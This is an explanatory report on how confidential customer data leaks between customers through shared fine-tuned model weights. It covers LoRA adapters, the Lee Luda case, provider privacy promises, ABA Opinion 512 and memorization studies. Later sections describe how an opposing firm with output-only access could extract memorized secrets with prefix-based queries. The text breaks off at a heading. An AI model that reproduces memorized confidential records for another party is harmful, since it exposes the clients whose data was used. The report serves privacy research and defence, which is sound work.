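# Leakage of confidential information between customers through shared model weights

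## How customers' data enters a shared model

Many companies that sell AI tools hold confidential documents from a large number of customers, and those documents make good training material. A provider, the company that trains and serves a model, may train one model on all of these documents and then serve it to every customer. Text that the model generates for one customer can then contain another customer's confidential information, even if nobody has broken into a database. The information passes through the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and can appear in response to routine requests as well as requests designed to extract it.

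### From documents to weights

A language model takes in text as short pieces called tokens (a word, part of a word, or a digit or two) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Its weights, which number in the billions in large models, determine those probabilities. To write an answer, the system picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the computation again.

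At each position in a real document, the training program takes the probability *p* that the model assigned to the token that actually came next and computes a penalty of −log *p*. The penalty is close to zero when *p* is close to 1, and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The program then shifts the weights slightly to lower the penalty and repeats the process on more text.

This procedure does not separate what the provider wants in the model from what it would rather keep out. Suppose a contract contains the words "in full and final settlement the Company shall pay $3.8 million". Training adjusts the weights to make "settlement" more likely after "full and final", which is a drafting convention, and in the same way makes "3.8" more likely after "shall pay $", which is somebody's secret. Training on thousands of other contracts may or may not undo the second adjustment.

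Fine-tuning continues training a base model on a smaller, specialized set of text. The provider can let fine-tuning change all the model's weights, or keep them fixed and train a small additional set called an adapter. In the common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the provider leaves a table of weights *W* unchanged and trains two thin tables, *B* and *A*. The model then computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a *B* of 4,096 by 8 and an *A* of 8 by 4,096, the adapter for that table holds 65,536. Adapters therefore take little compute to train and little space to store, so a provider can keep many of them and load the one that a given request needs. But adapters are still weights, and a secret can end up in one as it can in a whole model.

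### Three ways to use the documents

Take an imaginary company that sells a contract-drafting tool to 40 law firms. Each firm uploads its past agreements so that the tool can draft in the way its lawyers like. The files of one of them, Firm A, include the settlement above: a client of the firm paid $3.8 million to end a dispute, and both sides promised to keep the figure secret. (The firm is the provider's customer. The client is the firm's, and may never have heard of the provider. Technical papers often write "client" where this example has "customer".)

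The company could provide a firm's documents to the model without changing its weights. When a lawyer at Firm A asks for a draft, the tool would add some of Firm A's own documents to the request, and the model would use them only to answer it. Alternatively, the company could train 40 adapters, one on each firm's documents, and load each only for that firm's requests. Firm A's adapter might then contain the settlement figure, but no other firm's requests would run through it.

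The company could instead fine-tune one model on the combined documents of all 40 firms, which is called pooled fine-tuning. A firm that has drafted three shipping contracts would get a model tuned on the hundreds that other firms have drafted, and a new firm would get a well-tuned model on its first day. But every firm's requests would also run through weights trained partly on Firm A's settlement.

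### Who takes part in a leak

Cross-customer leakage happens when one customer learns another's confidential information from the outputs of a model trained on it. If a model trained on several law firms' documents reveals one firm's settlement figure to another, that is clearly leakage. Getting better at drafting indemnity clauses for all of them doesn't count, since general drafting skill is what the firms are paying for. Some cases are harder to classify, such as a firm's usual negotiating position, which is a pattern but may also be a secret.

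Firm A cannot easily tell that its secret has leaked, because the leak happens in another customer's session and Firm A's own use of the tool continues as usual.

A lawyer at Firm B might see the $3.8 million figure by accident if she asks for a settlement clause and the draft already includes it. She may well take it for a placeholder and type over it. If the draft also names the parties, she has learned confidential information without seeking it.

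Firm C is suing the same client in a new case and would like to know what the client paid last time. It has output-only access, which means it can send queries and read the generated text but can't inspect the weights or the probabilities. This limits Firm C less than it may seem, because it can ask as often as its subscription permits and needs only the number from the model. It already knows details such as the parties' names, the year and the usual wording of such agreements.

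The provider, which is not the attacker here, holds the documents, the weights and the logs of what everyone asked. Its choices determine whether the figure enters shared weights, and only it can test for leaks across all 40 firms.

### Other shared stores that leak

When an AI product shows one customer's text to another, the model's weights are only one possible source. The product usually has several data stores around the model, and any of them can also expose one customer's data to another.

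| Where the information sits | How another customer comes to see it | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval index: a searchable store of documents from which the tool fetches passages to put into a request | The search runs over every firm's documents instead of the asker's own | Deleting the document, or limiting the search |
| Cache: saved answers that the tool reuses to save computation | The tool matches a new request to an answer it generated for another firm | Emptying the cache, or keeping one per firm |
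| Conversation memory: notes the tool keeps from earlier chats | The tool attaches the notes to the wrong account | Deleting the notes, or fixing the link |
| Any file store behind faulty access control | A permission error opens one firm's files to another | Correcting the permission |
| Shared weights | The model generates the information for anyone allowed to use it | Retraining without the document, or trying to remove its effect |

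The right-hand column shows the practical difference. In the first four rows, the data is stored as a record that an engineer can find, trace to a customer and delete. Nothing in a model's weights marks a number as having come from Firm A, so an engineer has no entry to set permissions on or delete.

To test which channel leaked the figure, an engineer can disconnect the model from every store and repeat the query. If the model still outputs $3.8 million and the query did not contain it, the figure is probably in the weights, although the model could have guessed a number that short.

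The wording of the leak is weaker evidence of its source. Lecture slides from Charles University (2025) describe older retrieval chatbots, which search a large stored corpus for inputs like the user's, rank the replies that went with them and return one. Such a system can't produce a sentence that isn't in its corpus, so a leak in altered words rules it out. But many current products retrieve a passage and have a language model rewrite it, so a paraphrase could have come from the retrieved passage or from the model's weights. A word-for-word copy doesn't identify the source either, because a model can reproduce memorized text exactly.

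### The case of Lee Luda

The South Korean chatbot Lee Luda (also written Iruda) shows why this distinction matters. Its developer, the Seoul start-up Scatter Lab, ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, that analyzed users' conversations from the messaging service KakaoTalk. On December 23, 2020, the company launched Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger with the persona of a 20-year-old student. The chatbot drew more than 750,000 users in three weeks, according to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021), and Scatter Lab suspended it in January 2021 amid complaints about its offensive remarks on minorities.

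In a second scandal, Scatter Lab's chatbot, Lee Lu-da, began giving out names, addresses and bank account numbers of people who had used the apps, according to Kim's *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data*. Daum's *Lee Lu-da outed as AI Frankenstein's monster* reports that one user who asked the chatbot for its home address received somebody else's. Scatter Lab said in its defense that it had de-identified all the training data, according to Asia Economy's *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations... AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues*.

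South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found on April 28, 2021 that Scatter Lab had trained its algorithms on about 9.4 billion KakaoTalk messages from some 600,000 users without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers or addresses. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* describes the decision in English. The commission also found that Scatter Lab had built a separate response database of about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties. Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* explains that the chatbot replied by selecting one of those sentences. The text of its replies therefore came from the database rather than from the model's weights.

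Users therefore saw words that a real woman had typed to somebody she knew. Training presumably shaped which words the chatbot chose, since Scatter Lab described an algorithm that finds the best response for the context. When Lee Luda sent out a stranger's address, the simplest explanation is that a sentence containing the address was among the 100 million and ranked highest. This could have happened without the model memorizing the address in its weights. The same explanation covers another complaint recorded by Asia Economy, from users who said that the chatbot answered in a similar tone when they mentioned an ex-lover's pet name. A rare pet name would tend to steer the search toward the conversation it came from.

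Lee Luda is therefore good evidence that private messages from one service's users can reach users of another. Because the chatbot could only pick stored sentences, its replies are poor evidence that language models memorize, and they would give little sign of whether Scatter Lab's weights held private messages.

In a third leak, Scatter Lab published user data directly. From October 2019 to January 2021, it had AI models posted on the code-sharing site GitHub together with 1,431 KakaoTalk sentences. These contained 22 given names and 34 place names, along with users' gender and their relationship to the person they were writing to.

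Scatter Lab had relied on the phrase "new service development" in terms that users accepted by logging in. The commission held that nobody could have foreseen Lee Luda from that phrase. It also doubted that users had agreed to any new service that might expose their conversations to other people, a point Park (2021) highlights in *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA*. This point is central to pooling customers' data. Scatter Lab had also failed to destroy the data of members who had left. For eight violations, including these, the commission imposed a 55.5 million won surcharge and a 47.8 million won administrative fine, a total of 103.3 million won (about $92,900), or about 15 US cents for each person whose messages Scatter Lab used.

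Users also sued Scatter Lab, and on June 12, 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for them. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* reports that the court found no clear and meaningful consent and rejected the company's arguments that it had pseudonymized the data sufficiently and that training counted as scientific research. The court awarded between 100,000 and 400,000 won per user. Scatter Lab appealed, as Lee (2025) reported that July in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*. Paying all 600,000 people the lowest award would cost 60 billion won, nearly 600 times the fine. Whether a given address had come from a database or from model weights made little difference to this liability, but it matters a great deal for fixing the problem, because Scatter Lab could delete a sentence from its database immediately but not from the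 weights.

### What providers promise

Leading providers now tell business customers that they do not train on their data unless the customer agrees. "We do not train our models on your data by default," OpenAI (2026) states on its enterprise privacy page, which covers its programming interface and the business, enterprise, healthcare and education versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* specifies that this data includes both what customers type and what the model returns. Neither document lists personal accounts among the products covered. OpenAI has trained on conversations from personal accounts unless the user switched the setting off, so a draft that a lawyer pastes into her own account could be used for training even if her firm's business account is excluded by default.

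OpenAI gives customers who want fine-tuning separate models. It promises that a customer's fine-tuned models are "never served to or shared with other customers", according to a July 2026 copy of its terms in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy*.

That promise binds OpenAI but not the companies that build on its service. Suppose the contract-drafting company builds its tool this way. To OpenAI, the company is one customer with one fine-tuned model. If the company fine-tunes that model on the pooled documents of 40 law firms and then serves it to all of them, OpenAI has kept its promise, but Firm A's figure is still in weights the firms share. A law firm that wants to know where its documents go has to ask the company it deals with.

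In September 2026 several large companies sought stronger data protections than the default. The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model Use* attributes this to growing "paranoia" over whether Anthropic or OpenAI could learn from customers' intellectual property. The immediate cause was a June policy change that let Anthropic keep usage logs from its Fable model for 30 days to guard against attacks. According to Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026), Nvidia limited Anthropic's model to less sensitive tasks and used its own Nemotron models for internal work. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton barred employees from using Anthropic's model on proprietary cybersecurity work. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, pressed for an irrevocable guarantee that Anthropic would retain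 nothing.

*AI数据隐私担忧升温，英伟达、Palantir等限制Anthropic模型使用，微软借机争夺企业客户*, a fuller account in Chinese by 李, adds that a large American utility dropped plans to test Fable on core power infrastructure when Anthropic refused it such a guarantee, but kept using Anthropic's products in finance and human resources. The drugmaker Novo Nordisk let staff use Claude on public and generic material but barred them from entering proprietary data. Anthropic responded that month by letting eligible companies keep the logs on their own servers, but reserved the right to withdraw this option.

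Keeping Firm A's requests in a log for 30 days does not change a model's weights, and both Anthropic and OpenAI repeated in September that they do not train on business customers' data by default. But retention requires the customer to trust the provider more, because the provider can later train on the log under revised terms, and the customer has no means of checking. This makes Palantir's insistence on the word "irrevocable" quite reasonable, even though the reports describe a fear of leakage and no confirmed instance of it.

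Two accounts of how OpenAI uses metadata (records about use, as opposed to the content itself) can hardly both be complete. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, OpenAI collects metadata only to understand how people use its services. But 李 reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company uses some of it to improve its models, including the one behind its disputed work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Anthropic, according to the Tom's Hardware article, aggregates and anonymizes the metadata it gathers and does not train on it.

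### The duty of confidentiality

For the 40 law firms, this is a professional duty as well as a contractual one. With limited exceptions, Rule 1.6 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct prohibits lawyers from revealing information relating to the representation of a client without the client's informed consent. In July 2024 the association's ethics committee applied the rule to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512.

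The committee was most worried about what it called self-learning tools, which keep learning from the information people enter. Before putting client information into any generative tool, a lawyer must assess who else might gain access to it. 2Civility's *Breaking Down the ABA's Guidance on Using Generative AI in Legal Practice* explains that this includes the risk of leakage between customers, where the information appears in outputs that other users of the same self-learning tool generate. The committee required lawyers to get the client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a self-learning tool. Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* notes the committee's view that boilerplate in an engagement letter is not enough.

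Firm A needs consent from the client who paid the $3.8 million and from every other client whose confidences are in the upload. The duty of confidentiality also covers former clients, whose papers make up most of an archive of past agreements. The client's consent may not be enough to share the settlement, because that client promised the other side to keep the figure secret.

The association's formal opinions are persuasive but do not bind state bars or courts, according to Mondaq's *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice*, and the committee conceded that changes in the technology might alter its conclusions. The opinion's category of self-learning tools was loose. 2Civility gives ChatGPT as an example, but a conversation with ChatGPT changes the weights only if OpenAI later trains on it, and OpenAI now excludes business accounts from training by default. A drafting tool that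 its maker regularly fine-tunes on the pooled documents of 40 firms fits the committee's description much better than most of the products lawyers had in mind in 2024.

One remark in the opinion concerns disclosure within a single firm. In a passage that appears in The Bar Examiner's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*, the committee wrote that a self-learning tool may improperly disclose one client's information "even if the tool is used exclusively by lawyers at the same firm". Large firms represent competitors and bar some of their lawyers from certain files. An adapter trained on Firm A's entire archive would keep the settlement figure from the other 39 firms, but could still reveal it to a Firm A lawyer who wasn't supposed to see it.

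## How fine-tuning memorizes a customer's records

A model can output the settlement figure from its weights only if training stored the figure there, whether the provider trains one adapter for each firm or one model for all 40.

### One settlement figure in training

Suppose the training program reaches Firm A's sentence "in full and final settlement the Company shall pay $3.8 million". Four tokens follow the dollar sign: "3", ".", "8" and "million". The base model might give them probabilities of 0.12, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.70 (invented for illustration). The probability of the whole continuation is their product, about 0.003, or one in 300. The penalties, −log *p* for each token, add up to 5.7.

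The program decides how far to shift each weight from the gradient, the rate at which the penalty changes with that weight. Most of the shift comes from the tokens the model predicted badly. At its last step, the model computes a score for every possible token and converts the scores to probabilities. The slope of the penalty with respect to a token's score is *p* − 1 for the token that actually came next, where *p* is the probability the model gave it, and for any other token it is that token's own probability. A training step therefore raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − *p* and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability.

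The model might already give "final" a probability of 0.98 after "in full and", so the push on it is only 0.02, compared with 0.90 for "8". Training therefore pushes hardest on the parts of a record that the model could not predict, which in a contract are mostly names, dates and sums of money.

The program carries these pushes back through the model's layers, where their effect depends on the preceding text. Firm A's agreement names the parties and the year, and training can link "3.8" to those details. Other agreements have different amounts after "shall pay $", so without details to tell the agreements apart, the pushes would work against each other.

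One pass through the data, called an epoch, usually raises the probabilities only part of the way. After several passes they might be 0.90, 0.97, 0.88 and 0.99, which gives the whole continuation a probability of 0.76. The output can change more abruptly than the probabilities do. Under greedy decoding, where the system always picks the most probable token, the correct amount appears as soon as each of its tokens is more probable than any alternative. The system can pick "8" at a probability of only 0.25 if no other token reaches that level. The generated text might therefore show a wrong amount after one pass and the right one after the next, even though the probability of the right one had been rising steadily.

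### Verbatim, near-verbatim and counterfactual memorization

*Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (Slack and Al Moubayed, 2025) uses a widely adopted definition of verbatim memorization. A passage in a training record is *k*-extractable if the model, prompted with the *k* tokens just before it and decoding greedily, generates a string that contains the passage exactly. In the law-firm tool, an engineer might enter the 20 tokens that precede the payment clause in Firm A's agreement. If the model continues with "the Company shall pay $3.8 million", the clause is 20-extractable.

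A model that continues with "the Company will make a payment of USD 3.8m" fails this test but discloses just as much. This is near-verbatim memorization, and scores for it depend heavily on the metric. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, scored a model's completions of a medical sentence by the longest run of words they shared with the original. A completion that ended in "maternal use of nimesulide" instead of "maternal nimesulide use" scored 54%, though it disclosed the same fact.

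Exact copies can be a tiny part of what a fine-tuned model reproduces from its training data. In *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) ran plagiarism-detection software on the outputs of a model fine-tuned on conversations between patients and doctors. The software matched 8.27% of the outputs to training texts, but only 0.02% were exact copies. The others reworded or condensed the training texts. Some of these were probably stock phrases, since the software also matched 1.60% of the same model's outputs before fine-tuning.

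Neither kind of match proves that the record was the source. If the prompt says that the Company shall pay four instalments of $950,000, the model can reach $3.8 million by arithmetic. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, make the same point about a model that correctly answers a sum it was trained on. Counterfactual memorization deals with this by comparing models trained with and without the record. In the form Savine gives, for a record *x*,

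mem(*x*) = E[*M*(*f*, *x*), with *x* in the training data] − E[*M*(*f*, *x*), without *x*]

where *M* measures how well the model *f* does on *x*, and E is an average over many training runs on random subsets of the data. A standard clause saying that English law governs the agreement would come out word for word either way, so its score is near zero. If the settlement figure has a probability of 0.76 in models trained on Firm A's agreement and 0.003 in the others, its score is about 0.76. This is the definition that best fits Firm A's complaint, since it isolates what the firm's upload changed. It is also the most expensive to measure, because it requires training the model many times.

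### Why an accurate model still memorizes

Even a well-trained drafting model may need to memorize particulars of a single agreement. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that on many kinds of data a learner must memorize rare examples to reach the best accuracy available. The argument is about classification, where a model assigns a label to each example. In a drafting tool, this could be a component that sorts clauses by type.

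Feldman observes that data fall into many subpopulations, a few common and many rare. An archive might hold thousands of ordinary confidentiality clauses and one clause on salvaging a sunken ship. Feldman assumes that a model often can't label examples from a subpopulation correctly until it has trained on at least one of them, and that the training algorithm isn't given the frequency of each subpopulation in advance.

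In a sample of *n* examples from long-tailed data, many subpopulations will appear exactly once. If salvage clauses make up about 1/*n* of all clauses, customers may well draft more of them, and a model that has memorized the first will label the next one correctly. If they are far rarer, memorizing the first one is useless. A single example is not enough to distinguish these cases, so a learner that avoids memorizing the useless examples must also miss the useful ones, which together make up a substantial share of future cases.

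Feldman turns this into an inequality:

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of once-only examples that the model mislabels)

When a model fails to fit an example that is the only one from its subpopulation, its error rises by τ₁, the average frequency of the subpopulations that appeared exactly once. Feldman works out a case with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, where the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. In this case, τ₁ is at least 0.47/50,000. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, so a model that fits none of them has an error about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible.

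Experiments on images have since supported the theory, as have experiments on language tasks, beginning with *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022). *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of their features. But a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), says it is unclear how far the theoretical settings apply to typical datasets. Another survey, *SoK* (2023), notes that not every memorized example helps on test data.

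Feldman's theorem concerns labels, which limits how far it applies to the law firms. Storing the wording of the only salvage agreement in the archive helps a model draft the next one, but storing the price barely helps. The theorem explains why a provider can't make training ignore rare records without losing quality, but it gives no reason to think that the tool needs the $3.8 million figure. Training stores that figure only because the penalty applies to every token alike.

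### How much the weights can hold

Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can memorize by training small models on random text. Each string had 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carried 11 bits of information and each string carried 704. Because no string helps to predict another, a model that predicts a training string better than chance must have stored information about it. As the team added more strings, the total stored information rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

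On ordinary text, the models memorized until this capacity was full. After that, they memorized less of individual passages and relied more on general patterns. When the training set was large enough and had no duplicates, they completed training passages no more often than passages they had not been trained on. This result describes the average passage in a huge training set, so it is less reassuring about an atypical passage, such as a confidential sum, in a small fine-tuning set.

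*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) repeats the random-text measurement on adapters and reports 2 to 3.4 bits per trained weight, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning of the same small model. The figure also depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per weight for models that memorize random labels instead of random text.

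Even by the low figures, an adapter has ample room for Firm A's settlement amount. The adapter described earlier for one table of weights has 65,536 numbers, so at 2 bits each it could hold about 131,000 bits. Picking out one settlement amount from a thousand plausible ones takes about 10 bits, so that adapter has room for roughly 13,000 such amounts, and a model has many tables.

### What raises memorization

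How much a model memorizes depends heavily on the kind of task and the number of passes through the training data. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned T5-base, an older Google model with 220 million weights, on several tasks. They entered the opening words of 10,000 training inputs and counted how often the model copied, reworded or condensed the rest of any training input.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | 1 pass | 3 passes | 5 passes | 10 passes |
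|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing news | 13.98% | 14.12% | 14.32% | 22.33% | 22.32% |
| Answering patients' questions | 1.60% | 1.60% | 3.30% | 6.22% | 8.27% |
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 0.78% | 0.78% | 0.79% | 0.80% | 0.79% |
| Finding answers in a passage | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.12% | 0.10% | 0.15% |

A single pass added almost no memorization, and neither did ten passes over film reviews. To check that the task and not the data made the difference, Zeng and colleagues trained the same base model twice on the same clothing reviews, once to summarize them and once to classify them. The summarizing model memorized more. They suggest that this is because a summarizer has to retain most of its input, while a classifier needs only a few telling words. Consistent with this, the summarizing model's attention (the weight it gives each input token as it writes) is spread widely,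 while the classifier's is concentrated on a few tokens. This correlation does not establish the cause. Still, drafting a contract is more like summarizing than classifying.

Larger models generally memorize more. Slack and Al Moubayed fine-tuned models from Pythia, a family of different-sized models with the same original training data. With no countermeasure, the suffix could be extracted for 12.2% of training samples from the model with 2.8 billion weights and 21.8% from the one with 12 billion. For Llama 3, with 70 billion, the figure was 25.7%. Zeng and colleagues had found that memorization grew with model size only in tasks that already produced a lot of it.

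Adapters tend to memorize less than full fine-tuning. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, report a significant reduction with LoRA, although *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out that they fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 model. The amount memorized also depends on where the adapters are placed. At nearly equal size, Tan and colleagues' adapters stored 3.06 bits per weight on the layers that process each position separately and 2.03 on the attention layers. A provider can also leave the model's weights unchanged and train only a short string of numbers that it puts in front of every request. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that memorization stayed low throughout training with this method but rose from pass to pass with LoRA.

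But an adapter can still memorize a lot. Tan and colleagues planted secret numbers in the answers of some training records and fine-tuned an adapter on them in the ordinary way. It stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% in eight-digit ones. When they trained the same adapter by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers that the model produces, it stored none, because the model rarely or never produced a secret and so received no reward for one.

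Repetition strongly increases memorization in controlled experiments. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, fine-tuned a model with 1.7 billion weights to rewrite rough emails, and planted made-up four-digit codes in some of them (planted secrets are called canaries). Codes that appeared twice left a detectable trace, and by four appearances the model generated many of them outright. With the smallest possible LoRA adapter, Savine recovered the full text of a record that appeared 16 times, but only when the system stuck closely to the most probable tokens. A settlement can easily appear that often in a firm's archive, in successive drafts, the signed copy, the covering letter and the version attached to a court filing.

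The number of times a code appears is not the only factor, even here. When every planted code in Schwarzschild and colleagues' data appeared twice, with no more frequent codes alongside, the trace disappeared. Timing also mattered, since a code that appeared a few times near the end of training could leave a stronger trace than one that appeared far more often at the start.

The factor with the most practical consequence may be which tokens the penalty covers. In supervised fine-tuning a record is usually a pair, an input *x* and a desired response *y*, and the program adds up the penalty over the response alone:

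loss = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends leaving the input out of the sum, partly because a penalty on prompts can make the model memorize them. The input still influences the weights, since the model uses it to predict the response.

Schwarzschild and colleagues put the code in every response and varied what the input contained. When the input also included the code, the model could copy it and barely memorized it, even after heavy repetition. A few repetitions were enough when the input left the code out, because the model could then lower the penalty only by storing it. In the drafting tool, this difference could depend on how an engineer builds the training pairs. If the input is a term sheet that states the $3.8 million and the response is the finished agreement, training mostly rewards copying. Training rewards memorizing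 the figure if the input is only "draft a settlement between these two parties".

### What early stopping catches

Providers commonly train until the model stops improving on text held back from training. Stopping then would prevent memorization if it came only from training too long. Slack and Al Moubayed tested this by fine-tuning eight models, with 1.4 billion to 70 billion weights, for up to eight passes over at most 5,000 samples. After every pass, they checked how many 20-token suffixes the models reproduced from prefixes of 12, 16 or 20 tokens.

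Memorization rose steeply in the first few passes through the training data, often well before the models reached their best performance, so much of it had already happened by the usual stopping point. Models stopped when they best predicted held-out text had memorized the most. Those stopped at their best task score had memorized less but predicted held-out text noticeably worse.

Partial matches gave the most useful warning. Slack and Al Moubayed counted how many runs of four, five or six tokens in the model's output also appeared in the true suffix, in any order. One pass before samples became extractable, they usually scored well above the rest. Stopping fine-tuning once the average score exceeded 20 cut memorization from 12.2% to 5.5% in the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model and from 25.7% to 11.6% in the largest Llama model. It also reduced task performance by about 8% on average, which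 is more than many providers would accept. The Llama model could still complete about 580 of the 5,000 samples word for word.

### Names that appeared only in the inputs

None of this shows what happens to confidential details that the model never has to produce. A customer's upload contains many of these, such as names and account numbers in a contract that have nothing to do with the clause the tool is learning to write. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studies this case with real hospital records.

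The team, mostly from the Technical University of Munich and its hospital, used 26,306 German discharge letters written between 1996 and 2014. They trained models to write the section on follow-up care from the rest of the letter, and masked the personal details they detected in that section. The names of patients and doctors therefore appeared in the inputs but not in the text the models learned to write. The team trained the models with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that compresses the base model to save memory.

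To test for memorization, they entered the 50 tokens before a name in a training letter and checked whether the model continued with that name. Formally, a name *s* of *N* tokens is extractable from its true prefix *c* if *s* is the most probable of all *N*-token continuations of *c*. An easier version of the test also supplied the first letter of the name. In the Llama model with 1 billion weights, the plain test found only one name before fine-tuning and one after. The table gives the number of correct completions in the easier version, with the number of different names in brackets.

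| Model | Base model | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 25 (15) | 91 (15) |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 40 (22) | 57 (25) |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 83 (41) | 48 (29) |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 16 (9) | 21 (12) |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 38 (24) | 24 (15) |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 90 (44) | 70 (36) |
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion | 15 (12) | 47 (19) |

The base models had presumably never processed these private letters, so their correct answers were most likely guesses. A model that sees "Dr." and an initial will sometimes be right if it guesses a common German surname. The base column therefore roughly approximates the "without" half of the counterfactual definition. Compared with that baseline, fine-tuning raised the number of correct answers in the four smallest models and lowered it in the three largest.

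The jump from 25 to 91 correct completions is the most striking result in the table, but also the least stable. When Szep and colleagues repeated that training run with four other random seeds, they got 29, 36, 36 and 36 correct completions, with at most 15 different names in any run. The repeats support a modest rise in correct completions but no rise in the number of people named.

A low count doesn't prove that the weights contain no names, however. Because the team had masked the names in the responses, fine-tuning also made the smallest Llama model write a mask where a name belonged more often, 4,507 times in the test, up from 1,788. The weights may still contain some of the names it masked. The fine-tuned model also gave the true names markedly higher probabilities than the base model did, which suggests the same thing. Part of that increase could come from learning how German hospital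 letters are laid out, and only a comparison with letters kept out of training would settle this.

Results for other data were just as mixed. On 2,553 pathology reports, the plain test recovered no names before or after fine-tuning. On synthetic financial documents, correct completions rose from 3,402 to 3,601, but the base model could already supply nearly all of those names. The task there was classification, which had produced hardly any memorization in Zeng and colleagues' work. Across all types of personal detail in the discharge letters, the share that the plain test recovered fell from 0.93% to 0.60%, mainly because the fine-tuned model stopped guessing postal codes.

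### Why repetition predicted so little

Szep and colleagues also compared how often each name occurred in the discharge letters with how often a fine-tuned model produced it. Frequency in the letters explained only 23.7% of the variation in the output. On the fitted line, each additional appearance in the output corresponded to about 21 more occurrences in the letters. They concluded that frequency is a poor predictor of this kind of memorization, which seems to contradict many studies that found repetition to be among the strongest factors.

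Part of the conflict is statistical. Schwarzschild and colleagues changed the number of copies of a code and kept its surroundings the same. Szep and colleagues compared thousands of different names in different surroundings, and a factor with a strong effect can explain little of the variation when everything else varies too. Their figure also comes from a single training run of the 1-billion-weight model, and it counts a name whenever the model produced it, even in response to a prefix from a different letter. Common surnames would appear often in such a count whether or not the model had memorized anybody.

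Savine's 16 copies each repeated a whole record, so every copy trained the model to produce the same words after the same prefix, whereas a surgeon's name in a thousand discharge letters follows many different passages. Some of the most frequent names in the hospital data were in the letters' headers, and the models memorized those only when the team raised the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) about tenfold.

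Using adapters may have contributed, since Wang and Li found that duplication did not have its usual effect under LoRA. But adapters can't be the main explanation, because Savine's repeated record also came out of a LoRA adapter.

The best explanation is what training required the model to write. The hospital models never had to write a name, so repeating one created little pressure to memorize it. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' experiment, even heavy repetition had little effect when the code was visible in the input, but a few copies were enough when it was hidden. Repetition multiplies the pressure created by a single copy. That pressure may be close to zero for a name in a letterhead, but when the drafting tool must write a settlement figure into an agreement from instructions that omit it, the pressure is about as strong as fine-tuning can make it.

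## How another customer can extract the records

Once training has stored the $3.8 million figure, the drafting tool gives it a high probability after certain words. Another firm sees the figure only when a request leads the model to those words. The request may be routine, or an opponent may have written it to extract the figure.

### Leaks that nobody asks for

Suppose a lawyer at Firm B asks the tool to draft a settlement agreement between a shipping company and its insurer. If the draft starts to follow the wording of Firm A's agreement, the text before the payment clause will resemble the text that preceded "$3.8 million" in training, and the model is likely to produce that figure next. The lawyer typed only a sentence or two, and the model wrote the rest of the text leading up to the figure.

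A model is more likely to complete a training record when the prompt contains more of the record's text. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, gave three open models the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens of 50,000 passages from a public collection of web text. They counted a passage as exposed if the model gave its next 32 tokens a probability above about one in nine million. This threshold is generous, since an attacker would need millions of automated attempts to recover a passage at that level. For the Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, 318 passages were exposed when the prompt contained 32 tokens and 858 when it contained 128.

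Real requests also contain instructions, notes and retrieved documents. When Satvaty and colleagues put another document in front of the prefix, most of the exposed passages stayed exposed. Some dropped below the threshold, and a smaller number rose above it. Nearly all of the passages that changed were already close to the threshold. A provider that tests its model with prefixes alone should therefore find the strongly memorized records, but may miss a few that the model reveals only in ordinary use.

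### Starting from known text

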